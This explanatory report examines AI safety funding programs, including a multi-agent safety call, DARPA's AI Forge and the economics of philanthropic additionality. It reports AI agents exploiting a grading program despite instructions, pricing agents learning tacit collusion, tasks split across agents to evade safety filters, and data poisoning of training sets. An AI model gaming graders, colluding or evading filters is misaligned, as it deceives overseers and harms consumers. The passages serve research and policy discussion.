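The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to the fund's current page, *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum hasn't published the balance. If the total was close to $10 million, subtracting the second round's grants leaves less than $5 million, and the first round's grants reduce that further.

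In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed no open call, and its latest news was the December 2025 announcement of the winners. It gave the fund's size as "$10 million+", the same as at the launch, and named no new contributors. An earlier version of the page described the fund as "administered independently", but the current one uses "independent" only for the research. It doesn't explain who will choose the bottlenecks or whether researchers will be able to propose their own projects.

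## The 2026 joint call on the safety of interacting AI agents

Schmidt Sciences, which contributes to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, also runs a joint call that opened on 11 June 2026. Government, philanthropy and industry all take part, but no government body hosts it. The other partners are Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; ARIA, a British government agency; and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on helping AI systems cooperate. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the partners offered up to $10 million to researchers worldwide.

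The call is about AI agents that have different principals, the organisers' term for the people or companies that agents work for. Most groups of agents today have a single principal, who can change their instructions or switch them all off. The organisers expect that millions of agents with different principals will soon negotiate and trade with one another, and nobody will have that power over all of them.

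### How acceptable agents can cause harm together

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost each shop £60. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match, and nobody will pay more than £100. Each shop has an AI agent that sets the price every morning and tries to maximise profit.

A tester could check one agent by running it against a simulated rival that always charges £100. If the agent also charges £100, it sells 50 pairs a day at a profit of £40 each and makes £2,000. At £99 it sells 100 pairs and makes £3,900. The agent learns to undercut its rival, as a competition regulator would hope, and the other shop's agent passes the same test.

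In the real market, the rival reacts. Suppose each agent has learned to respond to any price cut by dropping its own price to £65 the next day and keeping it there. An agent that cuts its price to £99 makes £3,900 on the first day, but then both shops charge £65 and make £250 a day each. Over ten days, the agent makes £6,150 if it cuts its price and £20,000 if it stays at £100. Both agents therefore keep charging £100, even though neither shop asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message.

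Economists call this tacit collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn it just by observing the market. The test missed the problem because its simulated rival never responded.

A group of agents can also fail when someone splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and gives each to a different agent, so that no agent's safety filter catches it. Mistakes can spread from agent to agent too. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agents with many connections coordinate quickly but also pass on errors quickly, while sparse connections contain errors but make it harder for the group to correct them.

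Google DeepMind saw both effects when it set 100 of its Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating. DeepMind ran all of these agents and could have stopped the experiment, but the call concerns the harder case in which no one can stop all the agents involved.

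### The four priority areas

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the call's research agenda, starts with sandboxes and testbeds, which are controlled environments where researchers can watch many agents interact. The organisers especially emphasise these because researchers can't compare methods without them. A testbed for the headphone market would need agents built on leading models, with realistic tools and memory, running for long enough to learn from one another. It would also need evidence that its results hold in real markets. Because large simulations are expensive, the organisers invite research on whether smaller models can stand in for the leading ones.

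The next area, the science of agent networks, is about predicting how a group will behave from the properties of its members and the connections between them. For example, collusion might be common with two shops and rare with ten, with an abrupt drop somewhere in between. The organisers also want a workable definition of a "collective agent", a group that pursues something like a goal that none of its members has. Existing definitions tend to require too many observations or to be hard to apply to real systems.

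Research on agent infrastructure covers the systems agents use to identify themselves, build a reputation and make binding promises. Methods designed for people may fail because anyone can copy an agent. If customers learn to avoid a dishonest agent, its owner can replace it with an identical one under a new name. The organisers are also interested in promises that bind one agent only if the other is bound too. Such promises could help agents keep a fair bargain, but could also help the two shops' agents keep prices high.

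The last area is oversight and control. A regulator who sees two identical prices needs to tell collusion from an innocent cause, such as a rise in both shops' costs. If the agents are colluding, the regulator also needs to trace which behaviour sustains it. The agenda mentions limits on how often agents can act, which might help in this case. If each shop could change its price only every ten days, an agent that undercut its rival would make £39,000 before the rival could respond, so it would have a much stronger incentive to cut its price.

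The organisers exclude research on the safety of individual agents, including most of what the Alignment Project and NSF funded. They also exclude any project whose main result is a more capable system with safety analysis added afterwards, "regardless of framing". The second rule resembles NSF's rule against proposals that only improve performance, and it addresses the old worry about capabilities research being relabelled as safety research.

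The call also excludes toy systems. The headphone market would count as a toy system unless the applicants had a credible way to extend their findings to agents that use language, tools and long-term memory. The Yale and MIT theorists whom the Alignment Project supports might have struggled to qualify with a paper as stylised as their first.

### The three founding papers

The organisers name three papers as the inspiration for the call, and each came from one of the partners.

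*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. The paper defines AGI as an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyze them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. There might be no clear moment when such a system arrives, and developers who test models one at a time could miss it.

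The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) ten months earlier. The paper describes dangers such as collusion, conflict and new kinds of security flaw. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led its more than 40 authors and also wrote the foundation's announcement of the joint call.

ARIA contributed the thesis for its own Scaling Trust programme. In it, ARIA argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary, partly so that no central body has to control them.

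Two of the DeepMind authors, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also appear in the author list of the foundation's report, as reproduced in Shallow Review's survey *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*. The report groups its authors by the size of their contribution, and their positions suggest that Franklin was a minor contributor and Krier an adviser. The two papers therefore aren't fully independent, but the overlap is small.

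Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for an economy of agents. The call adopts some of them and leaves others out.

| Layer in the DeepMind paper | Examples | Place in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agent identities, reputation, automatic halts | Mostly in scope |
| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to attack, interpretability | Out of scope |
| Monitoring and oversight | Spotting new group abilities, tracing failures | In scope |
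| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on monopoly | Mostly out of scope |

The call also rules out solutions that need one overseer for all agents. The DeepMind paper proposes more central control, including a market directory where every agent must register and the power to halt all non-essential activity. On this point the call is closer to ARIA's thesis. The call also covers collective agents, as does the foundation's report, which lists "emergent agency" among the risks. DeepMind's paper was an important source for the call, but the organisers did not follow it throughout.

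### Grants, review and compute

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or other focused investigation, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious project. Both kinds of grant last one to two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000.

Schmidt Sciences receives the applications and answers applicants' questions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the application rules, all the parties supporting the call consider the proposals. One or more of them then fund each winning proposal and may add their own conditions. The arrangement resembles the Alignment Project's, except that a foundation fills AISI's role.

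The organisers judge proposals on their fit with the agenda, scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, team and cost. They also consider "philanthropic fit", which is whether market or incentive failures make companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The Alignment Project did not have this criterion. DeepMind is well placed to judge what AI companies already plan to do, but it also has an interest in the outcome of that judgement.

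The rules don't specify who scores the proposals, whether outside experts take part, or what happens when the funders disagree. Companies can't lead a project but can join one led by a university or nonprofit. The published rules don't stop Google employees from joining a team whose proposal Google DeepMind then considers, whereas NSF barred its donors' employees from taking part in any proposal.

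The partners haven't published how much each is paying. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, Hammond describes Google.org as a source of funding, programmes and technical expertise for nonprofits, but doesn't give its share. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows that ARIA also pays for Scaling Trust projects directly, so outsiders can't tell whether it added new money to the joint call.

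Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects one year at a time, and the next payment depends on progress. It will pay for several years at once if a university needs the whole sum before it can hire a postdoctoral researcher. It usually lets grantees keep their intellectual property, whereas Alignment Project grantees must license theirs to the fund.

The organisers do not promise compute credits or access to any company's models. Grantees can spend their money on cloud computing, but research of this kind could use it up quickly. A run with 1,000 agents, each taking 100 steps a day for 30 days and processing 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per step, would use 30 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that run would cost $30,000. Ten runs would use up the largest of the smaller grants, leaving nothing for salaries.

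Schmidt Sciences offered more computing support in an earlier call on trustworthy AI. That offer, reproduced on the grants website Granted AI, included access to the foundation's own computers and credits for leading companies' models. The partners may still arrange something similar for individual winners.

The organisers planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. They had not announced any by 5 December, although they may have told some applicants privately.

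### A neglected subject and a developer's agenda

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, gave the main argument for the call in an interview for *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026). "There just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet," he said, and he wanted there to be one. He thought universities could look further ahead than company laboratories. The organisers add that market forces will solve some of the problems but not others. The collusion in the headphone example is plausibly one that would be left unsolved, since neither shop loses money from it or has much reason to pay for research that would end it.

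Shah's description is a little too strong. The Cooperative AI Foundation was already making grants in 2023, including $134,175 to an MIT researcher for a contest that drew 117 teams. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, has run its own call on the security of multi-agent systems, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Student interest was also growing before the joint call opened. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. Schmidt Sciences had also included multi-agent risks in an earlier research agenda.

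But the field is small. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of about ten people work full time on theory for aligning multiple AIs, which is only part of the subject. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 25 people for two years. The organisers' best argument for the call is that the subject was neglected, but that neglect also gives them more power to define it, which is a reason to look closely at the call's scope.

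Google has a commercial interest in that scope because it sells AI agents and in 2025 introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard way for agents to communicate. In the research agenda, the organisers cite A2A as an example of existing infrastructure and ask researchers to strengthen such systems instead of replacing them. They reason, sensibly, that a safer rival may never catch on once many companies have adopted a standard. But this advice also suits Google, whose standard is already in use. If A2A had a basic flaw, a researcher could expose it under this call but would find it harder to get funding for an alternative.

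The organisers also exclude unequal access to powerful agents and the concentration of power, which they consider a separate agenda. The call is narrower here than DeepMind's own paper, in which Tomašev and colleagues proposed taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power. A large AI company might welcome this exclusion, but a $10 million fund has to leave out many topics, and nothing published shows which partner asked for the exclusion.

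Google DeepMind continues to promote the idea behind its paper. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay from the company's DeepMind Institute, argues that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. Still, the foundation's report, which drew on dozens of researchers, had described many of the same dangers before DeepMind published its paper, so it is unlikely that DeepMind invented the problem to suit itself. The company's influence is easier to see in the call's assumption that millions of agents will soon be interacting. Researchers can propose ways to make those interactions safer, but a policy study of whether companies should release so many agents would be out of scope.

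## AI Forge: two US agencies and an agenda drawn up with AI companies

AI Forge is a US research program on AI for national security. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the US military, developed it with NSF. Both agencies worked closely with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI companies helped write the program's agenda, much as Google DeepMind helped shape the multi-agent call as a partner. The organisers have not announced a cash contribution from any company, so AI Forge counts as a joint fund mainly because industry has had a say in what it will study.

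### How the agencies and companies set the agenda

The program began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with US CAISI and NSF. The government had therefore chosen these three subjects before it asked companies to help pick problems within them.

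AI companies helped draw up the agenda at a workshop in January 2026, which brought together eight developers of leading AI models, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed in June, the participants reached a consensus on the challenges. The report also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with its authors. DARPA did not name the eight companies or describe what each proposed, so outsiders can't trace any challenge to a particular company.

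Universities will lead all the research, but neither the report nor the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), mentions academics among the workshop's participants. DARPA consulted universities on 1 June, when it published the report with a request for information, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university had three weeks to describe its AI research and rank the three subjects by interest, but DARPA did not ask whether it had chosen the right challenges. It received nearly 130 responses.

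Companies also have a regular channel to US CAISI, one of the bodies guiding the program. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The name matches President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence", which Croxton (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence*.

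DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months. The second list has nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth subject, assurance, or gathering evidence that a system deserves trust for a particular job. The list is in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform.

| Subject | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges in the second list |
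|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Both assurance challenges overlap with earlier ones. DARPA had previously listed one of them, verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, under interpretability. The other, justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change, resembles an earlier challenge under control. The nine titles are also broader than the original 15, so a subject that no longer has its own heading, such as defending groups of agents, may still be eligible.

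### Finding causes and surviving poisoned data

The first challenge in the June report is to move interpretability research from correlations to causes. Suppose a model reads helicopters' maintenance records and flags some aircraft for inspection. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that is present for 90 of the 100 aircraft it flags. The pattern might cause the flags or merely accompany them. To find out, the researchers switch the pattern off and run the model again. If 85 of the 90 flags disappear, the pattern helps to cause them. If only two disappear, the model is mostly relying on something else.

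Academic researchers have begun to develop causal methods, and DARPA wants to turn them into tools that operators can use to predict a model's behaviour. For example, if the pattern turned out to represent the name of the air base instead of any sign of wear, operators could predict that the model would make mistakes when the helicopters moved to another base. DARPA also wants to know how a model's internal mechanisms behave under stress and how they change while the model is in use.

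Research on control aims to make AI systems carry out people's intentions reliably and to let people correct or stop them when they don't.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly while someone attacks it. One of DARPA's challenges concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants files in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a situation the attacker chooses. According to DARPA, a small number of files can be enough, and that number stays constant as the dataset grows. The planted files are therefore harder to find in a larger dataset, but the attack is no harder to carry out. If 500 files were enough, for example, they would make up 0.05% of a dataset of a million files and 0.00005% of a dataset of a billion.

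DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that internet data is clean. So it asks for ways to limit the influence of suspect data, training methods that resist poisoning, and tests that detect a hidden flaw even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

Researchers can already guarantee such a limit for simple classifiers. They assign each file to one of 1,000 groups by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. A planted file can then change at most one vote. If one answer would otherwise win by 600 votes to 400, an attacker with 99 files can't change the result, because that answer would still win by at least 501 to 499. But each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, and training 1,000 large language models would be far too expensive. DARPA's challenge is to find a comparable method that works for large language models.

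### Who pays

Thirteen government bodies sponsor AI Forge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Besides DARPA, NSF and US CAISI, they include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, US Cyber Command and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The program's published descriptions don't give a total budget or each sponsor's share, so it is unclear how much NSF is paying or whether every sponsor pays.

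No foundation appears among the sponsors or in the official descriptions of the program. The role of companies is less clear. In its launch announcement, DARPA expected universities, industry and government to "fund, guide, and manage" the projects together, which would allow companies to contribute money. SIGDIAL's *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), the abstract of a talk by DARPA's program manager Matthew Marge, describes AI Forge as a "strategic public-private partnership". But GovSignals names only government bodies and universities as participants.

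DARPA promises researchers access to leading models and the computing power to use them. In the first cycle, applicants estimated how much cloud computing or model credit they needed and left the cost out of their main budgets. There was no fixed limit per project. GovSignals doesn't explain who covers this cost. Companies might donate the credits, or the government might buy them, in which case some of the program's money could go to companies that helped set its agenda.

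The promise could greatly expand what universities can study, but DARPA hasn't specified which kind of access companies will provide. Ordinary credits usually let researchers only send a model questions and read its answers, while a team that wants to trace the causes of a model's decisions needs access to its internal workings. Without that access to the leading models, interpretability teams would have to use models with downloadable weights, which they can already do without AI Forge.

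### How the forum works

DARPA awards the projects indirectly, through a forum that universities join to compete. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the forum. Each university can enter one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. A year later, each winning team demonstrates its results to the council.

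The council has the final say, but GovSignals doesn't list its members. Companies may have seats on it, since DARPA designed the forum to include them. In June, DARPA warned universities that company representatives might review their responses to the request for information once the companies had joined. If companies sit on the council, they will have helped choose both the challenges and the people who work on them. Otherwise, their influence may be largely limited to choosing the challenges.

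In the request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, and expected to make several awards annually. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, including overheads. NSF's earlier safety program had the same maximum per project, but over four years. The one-year limit, like the AI Safety Fund's, favours laboratories that already have staff over new teams and long-term theory.

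DARPA wants members of the forum to share the intellectual property from projects, preferably under permissive open-source licences. It told universities to respond only if they could accept a sharing arrangement. GovSignals encourages winners to use Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. An AI company and its smaller competitors could therefore all build the results into their products without paying for them.

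The forum has 129 participating institutions by GovSignals' latest count. The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the platform shows no active projects or published results, and DARPA and NSF have not announced any awards. The council may have chosen teams whose subcontracts are still under negotiation. GovSignals promised the next schedule for 23 October, and unsuccessful universities can resubmit a revised idea if it fits the new challenges.

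### Do these problems lack commercial appeal?

DARPA and NSF justify the program by arguing that private industry neglects its challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. It seems odd, then, that eight AI companies helped to choose them. DARPA also tells companies that the program can increase their credibility in national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Those are commercial advantages for a company that hopes to sell to the military or expects its products to face official tests.

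Several of the challenges would also interest ordinary customers. A bank that uses AI agents doesn't want them to leak account details, and any company that trains models on web pages has reason to worry about poisoned data. A year before the June report, Kraprayoon (2025) argued in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that the private and public sectors both need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure. The Frontier Model Forum's work on jailbreaks suggests that developers care about robustness too.

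The official argument is stronger for problems that few customers outside government have. An intelligence agency may need an AI agent that works with both classified and unclassified files without transferring information between them. A military system may have to keep learning during a conflict while an enemy feeds it false data. Companies could solve such problems, but the market is small compared with that for office software.

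Companies may also underinvest in problems they all share. If one developer paid $3 million for a reliable test for hidden flaws and published it, its competitors would benefit as much as it did. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning it comes before the stage at which companies compete over products. This kind of work can need public money even though companies have an interest in the results.

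Company staff also know which problems their employers already work on, so their advice could have helped the agencies avoid duplication. But they had a reason to recommend problems that their employers would otherwise have paid to solve. DARPA doesn't report what companies spend on any of the 15 challenges, so it is hard to tell how much of the program's research would have happened anyway. The case for public money is stronger for challenges that depend on military conditions than for those that any business using AI agents would want solved.

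### What the national-security framing includes and leaves out

The framing makes attackers central to the agenda, whereas NSF's earlier program excluded them. It also emphasizes the evidence that officials need before they approve a system for dangerous work. DARPA takes seriously the possibility that an AI agent's goals may differ from its operator's, a central concern of alignment research. Because the projects must be fundamental research and the results should be open source, civilian researchers could use much of the work, as could rival governments.

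The framing may also make the research easier to fund. Gianchandani, who leads NSF's technology directorate, spoke at a Washington meeting on the agency's national-security mission shortly before a columnist at The Cipher Brief learned of the president's 2027 budget request. The request would cut federal research and development while raising defence spending to nearly $1.5 trillion. Congress may not approve it, but researchers who want government money for interpretability have an incentive to describe their work in military terms.

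The agenda has much less on harm from systems that work as their operators intend, such as a surveillance system that follows its instructions but violates the rights of the people it watches. DARPA includes privacy among the needs of national security, but none of the 15 challenges is mainly about people's rights or who should decide what a system is for. Researchers who work on conflicts between a user's wishes and the public interest would find little to apply for.

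DARPA also treats some decisions about using AI as settled. In the challenge on systems that keep learning after release, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Researchers can propose ways to make such systems safer, but a study of whether the military should use them at all would fit the challenge poorly. In several other challenges, DARPA asks for safeguards that do not reduce how well a system performs its mission. A safeguard that made an agent far safer but much slower might therefore lose to a weaker one.

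AI Forge's June report and the 2026 joint call both deal with groups of interacting agents, but their different framings lead to different questions. DARPA asks how a group can keep working after an enemy has taken control of some of its members. The joint call also covers agents that nobody has attacked, such as two pricing agents that learn to keep prices high. A defence that looks for intruders would not detect a problem with either agent.

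## Does philanthropic money add to government funding or replace it?

Unlike AI Forge, NSF's earlier safety program had a philanthropic donor, Open Philanthropy. Donors make such gifts partly because they hope the agency will spend more of its own money on the subject. But an agency that receives $5 million for a program it had already planned can move $5 million of its own money to something else, leaving the program no larger.

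### A formula for additionality

Suppose an agency spends an amount G on a subject from its own budget, and a donor spends an amount P. Without the partnership, they would have spent G₀ and P₀ on the same subject. The additional spending is

(G − G₀) + (P − P₀).

In the NSF program, P is the $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended. NSF planned to spend $20 million in total but didn't say how much would come from its own budget, so the $15 million for G is the total minus the gift. NSF has published the split for at least one other joint call. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, the agency and the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, would each pay up to $20 million for as many as two new institutes.

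Neither NSF nor Open Philanthropy has published an estimate of G₀ or P₀. The table shows how much the answer varies under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | G₀ | P₀ | Additional spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full additionality: neither would have funded the subject | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Partial additionality: both would have funded some of it | $9 million | $3 million | $8 million |
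| Almost none: NSF had planned a $19 million program of its own | $19 million | $0 | $1 million |

In the last row, NSF responds to the gift by spending $4 million less of its own money. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its $5 million on alignment research elsewhere, the partnership would have reduced total spending on the subject by $4 million.

The formula treats all the funded work as relevant, so its result needs to be multiplied by r, the share that counts as alignment research. If only four of the 20 known projects count (the three on generative models and Utah's on the alignment problem), r is 20%. Including the three on general learning methods raises it to 35%. Someone who counts a safe delivery robot as an AI system that does what people intend might put r close to 100%. Under full additionality, the partnership added $4 million, $7 million or about $20 million of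 alignment research, depending on the definition.

P₀ matters least of the three. Starting from full additionality, raising P₀ from zero to $5 million reduces the total from $20 million to $15 million, while raising G₀ from zero to $15 million reduces it to $5 million. Lowering r to 20% has a slightly larger effect, but anyone can estimate r from the project summaries. G₀ is the most serious gap because it depends on what NSF officials would have done in 2023 without a partner.

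NSF has long supported control theory and the other fields that most of the investigators came from, so some of the teams would probably have won NSF money for similar work through other programs. On the other hand, NSF may not have started a successor program because it was unwilling to pay for one alone, though its wider budget troubles in 2025 could explain the lack of a successor equally well.

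The best clue to P₀ is a forum comment by Peter Favaloro, who made grants on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy. He wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back its spending in this area, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If this was already true in 2023, Open Philanthropy might not have found another use for the $5 million that year. A gift to NSF needs few staff, because NSF reviews the proposals. But a foundation can keep unspent money, so a low P₀ in one year may only mean that it spends more in a later one.

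### What economists have measured

The simplest theory of crowding out assumes that donors care only about how much a charity has to spend. It predicts that if the government gives the charity an extra $100 of donors' taxes, donors will give $100 less. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains that the real effect should be smaller because people also give for enjoyment or to make others think well of them.

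The effect of philanthropic money on government funding is hard to measure because the same event can increase both. After an earthquake, for example, the government and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so their contributions rise together even if one partly replaces the other. A simple comparison of government and philanthropic spending on AI safety would have the same problem, because governments and donors both became more interested in the subject after ChatGPT's release.

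Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 US charities and found that private donations fell by about three quarters of the amount of a government grant, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a charity that received $1,000 from the government spent $141 less on fundraising and lost $757 in donations as a result. Apart from this effect, donations rose by $41. Many charities set a target for the year and stop asking for money once they reach it.

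Researchers may behave similarly. A professor who has just won a large NSF grant has less reason to apply to a foundation, so the foundation spends its money on something else without deciding to leave the subject.

A large early gift can also attract more money. Andreoni describes a rule of thumb that fundraisers for expensive projects, such as new buildings, should secure about 30% of the total from a few big donors before announcing the campaign. This reassures other donors that the project will go ahead. Open Philanthropy's $5 million, a quarter of the NSF program's budget, may have served a similar purpose. Officials have to write a call for proposals and recruit reviewers even for a small program, and an early commitment from a partner may make that effort easier to justify.

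Studies of universities are more encouraging than studies of charities. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations*, tracked US universities as their federal research funding changed. A university that improves may attract more of both kinds of money, so she also used factors that affected federal funding but not private donations. An extra federal dollar raised private donations by an average of 65 cents at research universities and lowered them by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. Donors may give more because they see a federal grant as a sign that expert reviewers thought highly of a university's research.

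Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2014), in *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment*, used a similar statistical method to study biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003, when the US National Institutes of Health budget doubled, each federal dollar led to another 26 cents of research money from other sources. From 2006, federal money was harder to win, and the most research-intensive universities used other funds to keep their spending stable. Some of these universities' federally funded research would evidently have continued without federal grants.

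If the 26-cent figure held for NSF's safety program, the winning teams would attract about $5.2 million on top of the $20 million. The additionality formula excludes this money because it comes from neither partner. The money wouldn't appear in the project budgets either, because NSF barred applicants from promising contributions from their universities.

These studies measure how other funders respond to government money. A foundation considering a gift to NSF needs to know how the government will respond to private money, which is G − G₀. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) tested both directions using data from nonprofits' tax returns. It found that government grants attracted private donations, especially to younger charities, but found no evidence that private donations affected government grants. The central estimates in an earlier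 version suggested that donations displaced some government money, but that result could have been due to chance.

This is only mildly reassuring for a large donor. A government is unlikely to notice one small gift to a charity, but Heutel points out that the effect may matter for a foundation making a large gift. He mentions the worry that Gates Foundation grants have led local governments to spend less on health. The average response across thousands of charities may also be a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's deal, because Open Philanthropy negotiated directly with the agency that set the program's budget.

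### The donors' argument over leverage

Donors say a gift has leverage if it leads someone else to spend more on the same thing. By the simplest count, Open Philanthropy's $5 million brought in $15 million from NSF, but NSF could equally say its $15 million brought in the $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If the program needed both contributions, each partner could take credit for all $20 million, and together they would claim $40 million.

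GiveWell's 2011 blog post *Leverage in charity* takes this reasoning to an extreme. A charity could ask 50 million people for $1 each, on the condition that everyone else gives too, and tell each of them that their dollar has a leverage of 50 million to one. GiveWell also warned that a high leverage ratio can be a bad sign. A government that already pays 90% of a project's cost probably wants it enough to pay the other 10%, so a donor who covers that 10% may only be saving the government money.

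NSF's share was about 75%, high enough for the warning to apply. But the warning is strongest for a project the government is already committed to, such as a vaccination campaign in its fifth year. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was new, and its budget followed a year of negotiation with the donor.

GiveWell later changed how it counts government money. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the change with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The purchase leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its $5,000.

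- In 2011, GiveWell would have counted the whole $10,000, which gives a cost of $10 per life.
- From 2014 to 2016, it would have counted only half of the government's money, because the alternative was half as effective. The cost falls to $7.50.
- Since the end of 2017, it has counted only the charity's $5,000 and subtracted the 250 lives that the government would have saved anyway. That gives $5,000 ÷ 750, or about $6.67.

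The newest method requires a donor to value whatever the government gives up. NSF might otherwise have spent its $15 million on different computer science. If Open Philanthropy thought a dollar of that research was worth a fifth as much as a dollar of AI safety research, it would have to subtract the equivalent of $3 million from the program's benefits.

The choice of method can matter a lot. Compared with counting all costs equally, the newest method made a deworming charity look twice as cost-effective and the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, look 20% less cost-effective. GiveWell conceded that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. They also leave out the long-term benefit that some donors care about most, that a government may take over a program once a donor has shown that it works. NSF has not taken over the program in this case.

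Donors have a similar argument about matching, in which a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give. The promise is misleading if the large donor would have given the money regardless. GiveWell criticised matching for this reason before it began offering its own matches. *GiveWell donation matching*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that GiveWell then mostly took the matching donors' word that their money depended on the match. The post suggests testing this more strictly by refusing some of the money and seeing whether the donors spend it on something equally good.

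jefftk points out in *Issues with Giving Multiplier* that even an honest donor may be answering the wrong question. Giving Multiplier is a website that matches donations to charities. Someone who learned about effective charities from the site can truthfully say that they would not have given if it had never existed. But they might still give the same amount to a similar charity if the site turned their money down today. For the NSF program, the equivalent question is what Open Philanthropy would have done with $5 million if NSF had declined it after a year of talks. By then Open Philanthropy's staff had settled on supporting research into safe AI systems, so they might well have looked for another way to fund it.

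### The claims made for NSF's program and AISI's funds

The participant who called Open Philanthropy's support essential to the NSF program did so in a line of thanks at the end of a forum announcement and gave no details. The remark deserves some weight because the writer knew about the negotiation, and NSF may well not have launched a dedicated program alone. But G₀ could still be several million dollars, since a team working on self-driving cars could have submitted a similar proposal to another part of NSF. The dedicated call may have changed what such a team proposed, for example by making it define safety for the whole car. The partial case in the table therefore seems more plausible than either extreme.

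OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project would cover about 12 projects at an average grant of £450,000. If the fund's £27 million total includes £5 million in cloud credits, the average cash grant was about £367,000, and OpenAI's money would cover about 15 projects.

OpenAI's claim that its money let UK AISI fund more already-vetted projects is plausible, because UK AISI still turned down 41 shortlisted proposals after the new money arrived. The dozen extra projects were probably the ones reviewers liked least among the 60 funded, since a fund that ranks its proposals pays for the best first.

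OpenAI's claim is only about what AISI could do with the money. The British government might have paid for some of those 12 projects itself, and some of the teams might have found another funder. OpenAI might also have spent the $7.5 million on other outside alignment research. In any of these cases, the contribution added less to total funding for alignment research, even if OpenAI's description is accurate.

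UK AISI's earlier Challenge Fund required that the research would not otherwise occur. Reviewers can partly check this by looking at the grants a team already holds. But applicants have an incentive to say that the work depends on the money, and they usually can't know whether another funder would have supported it.

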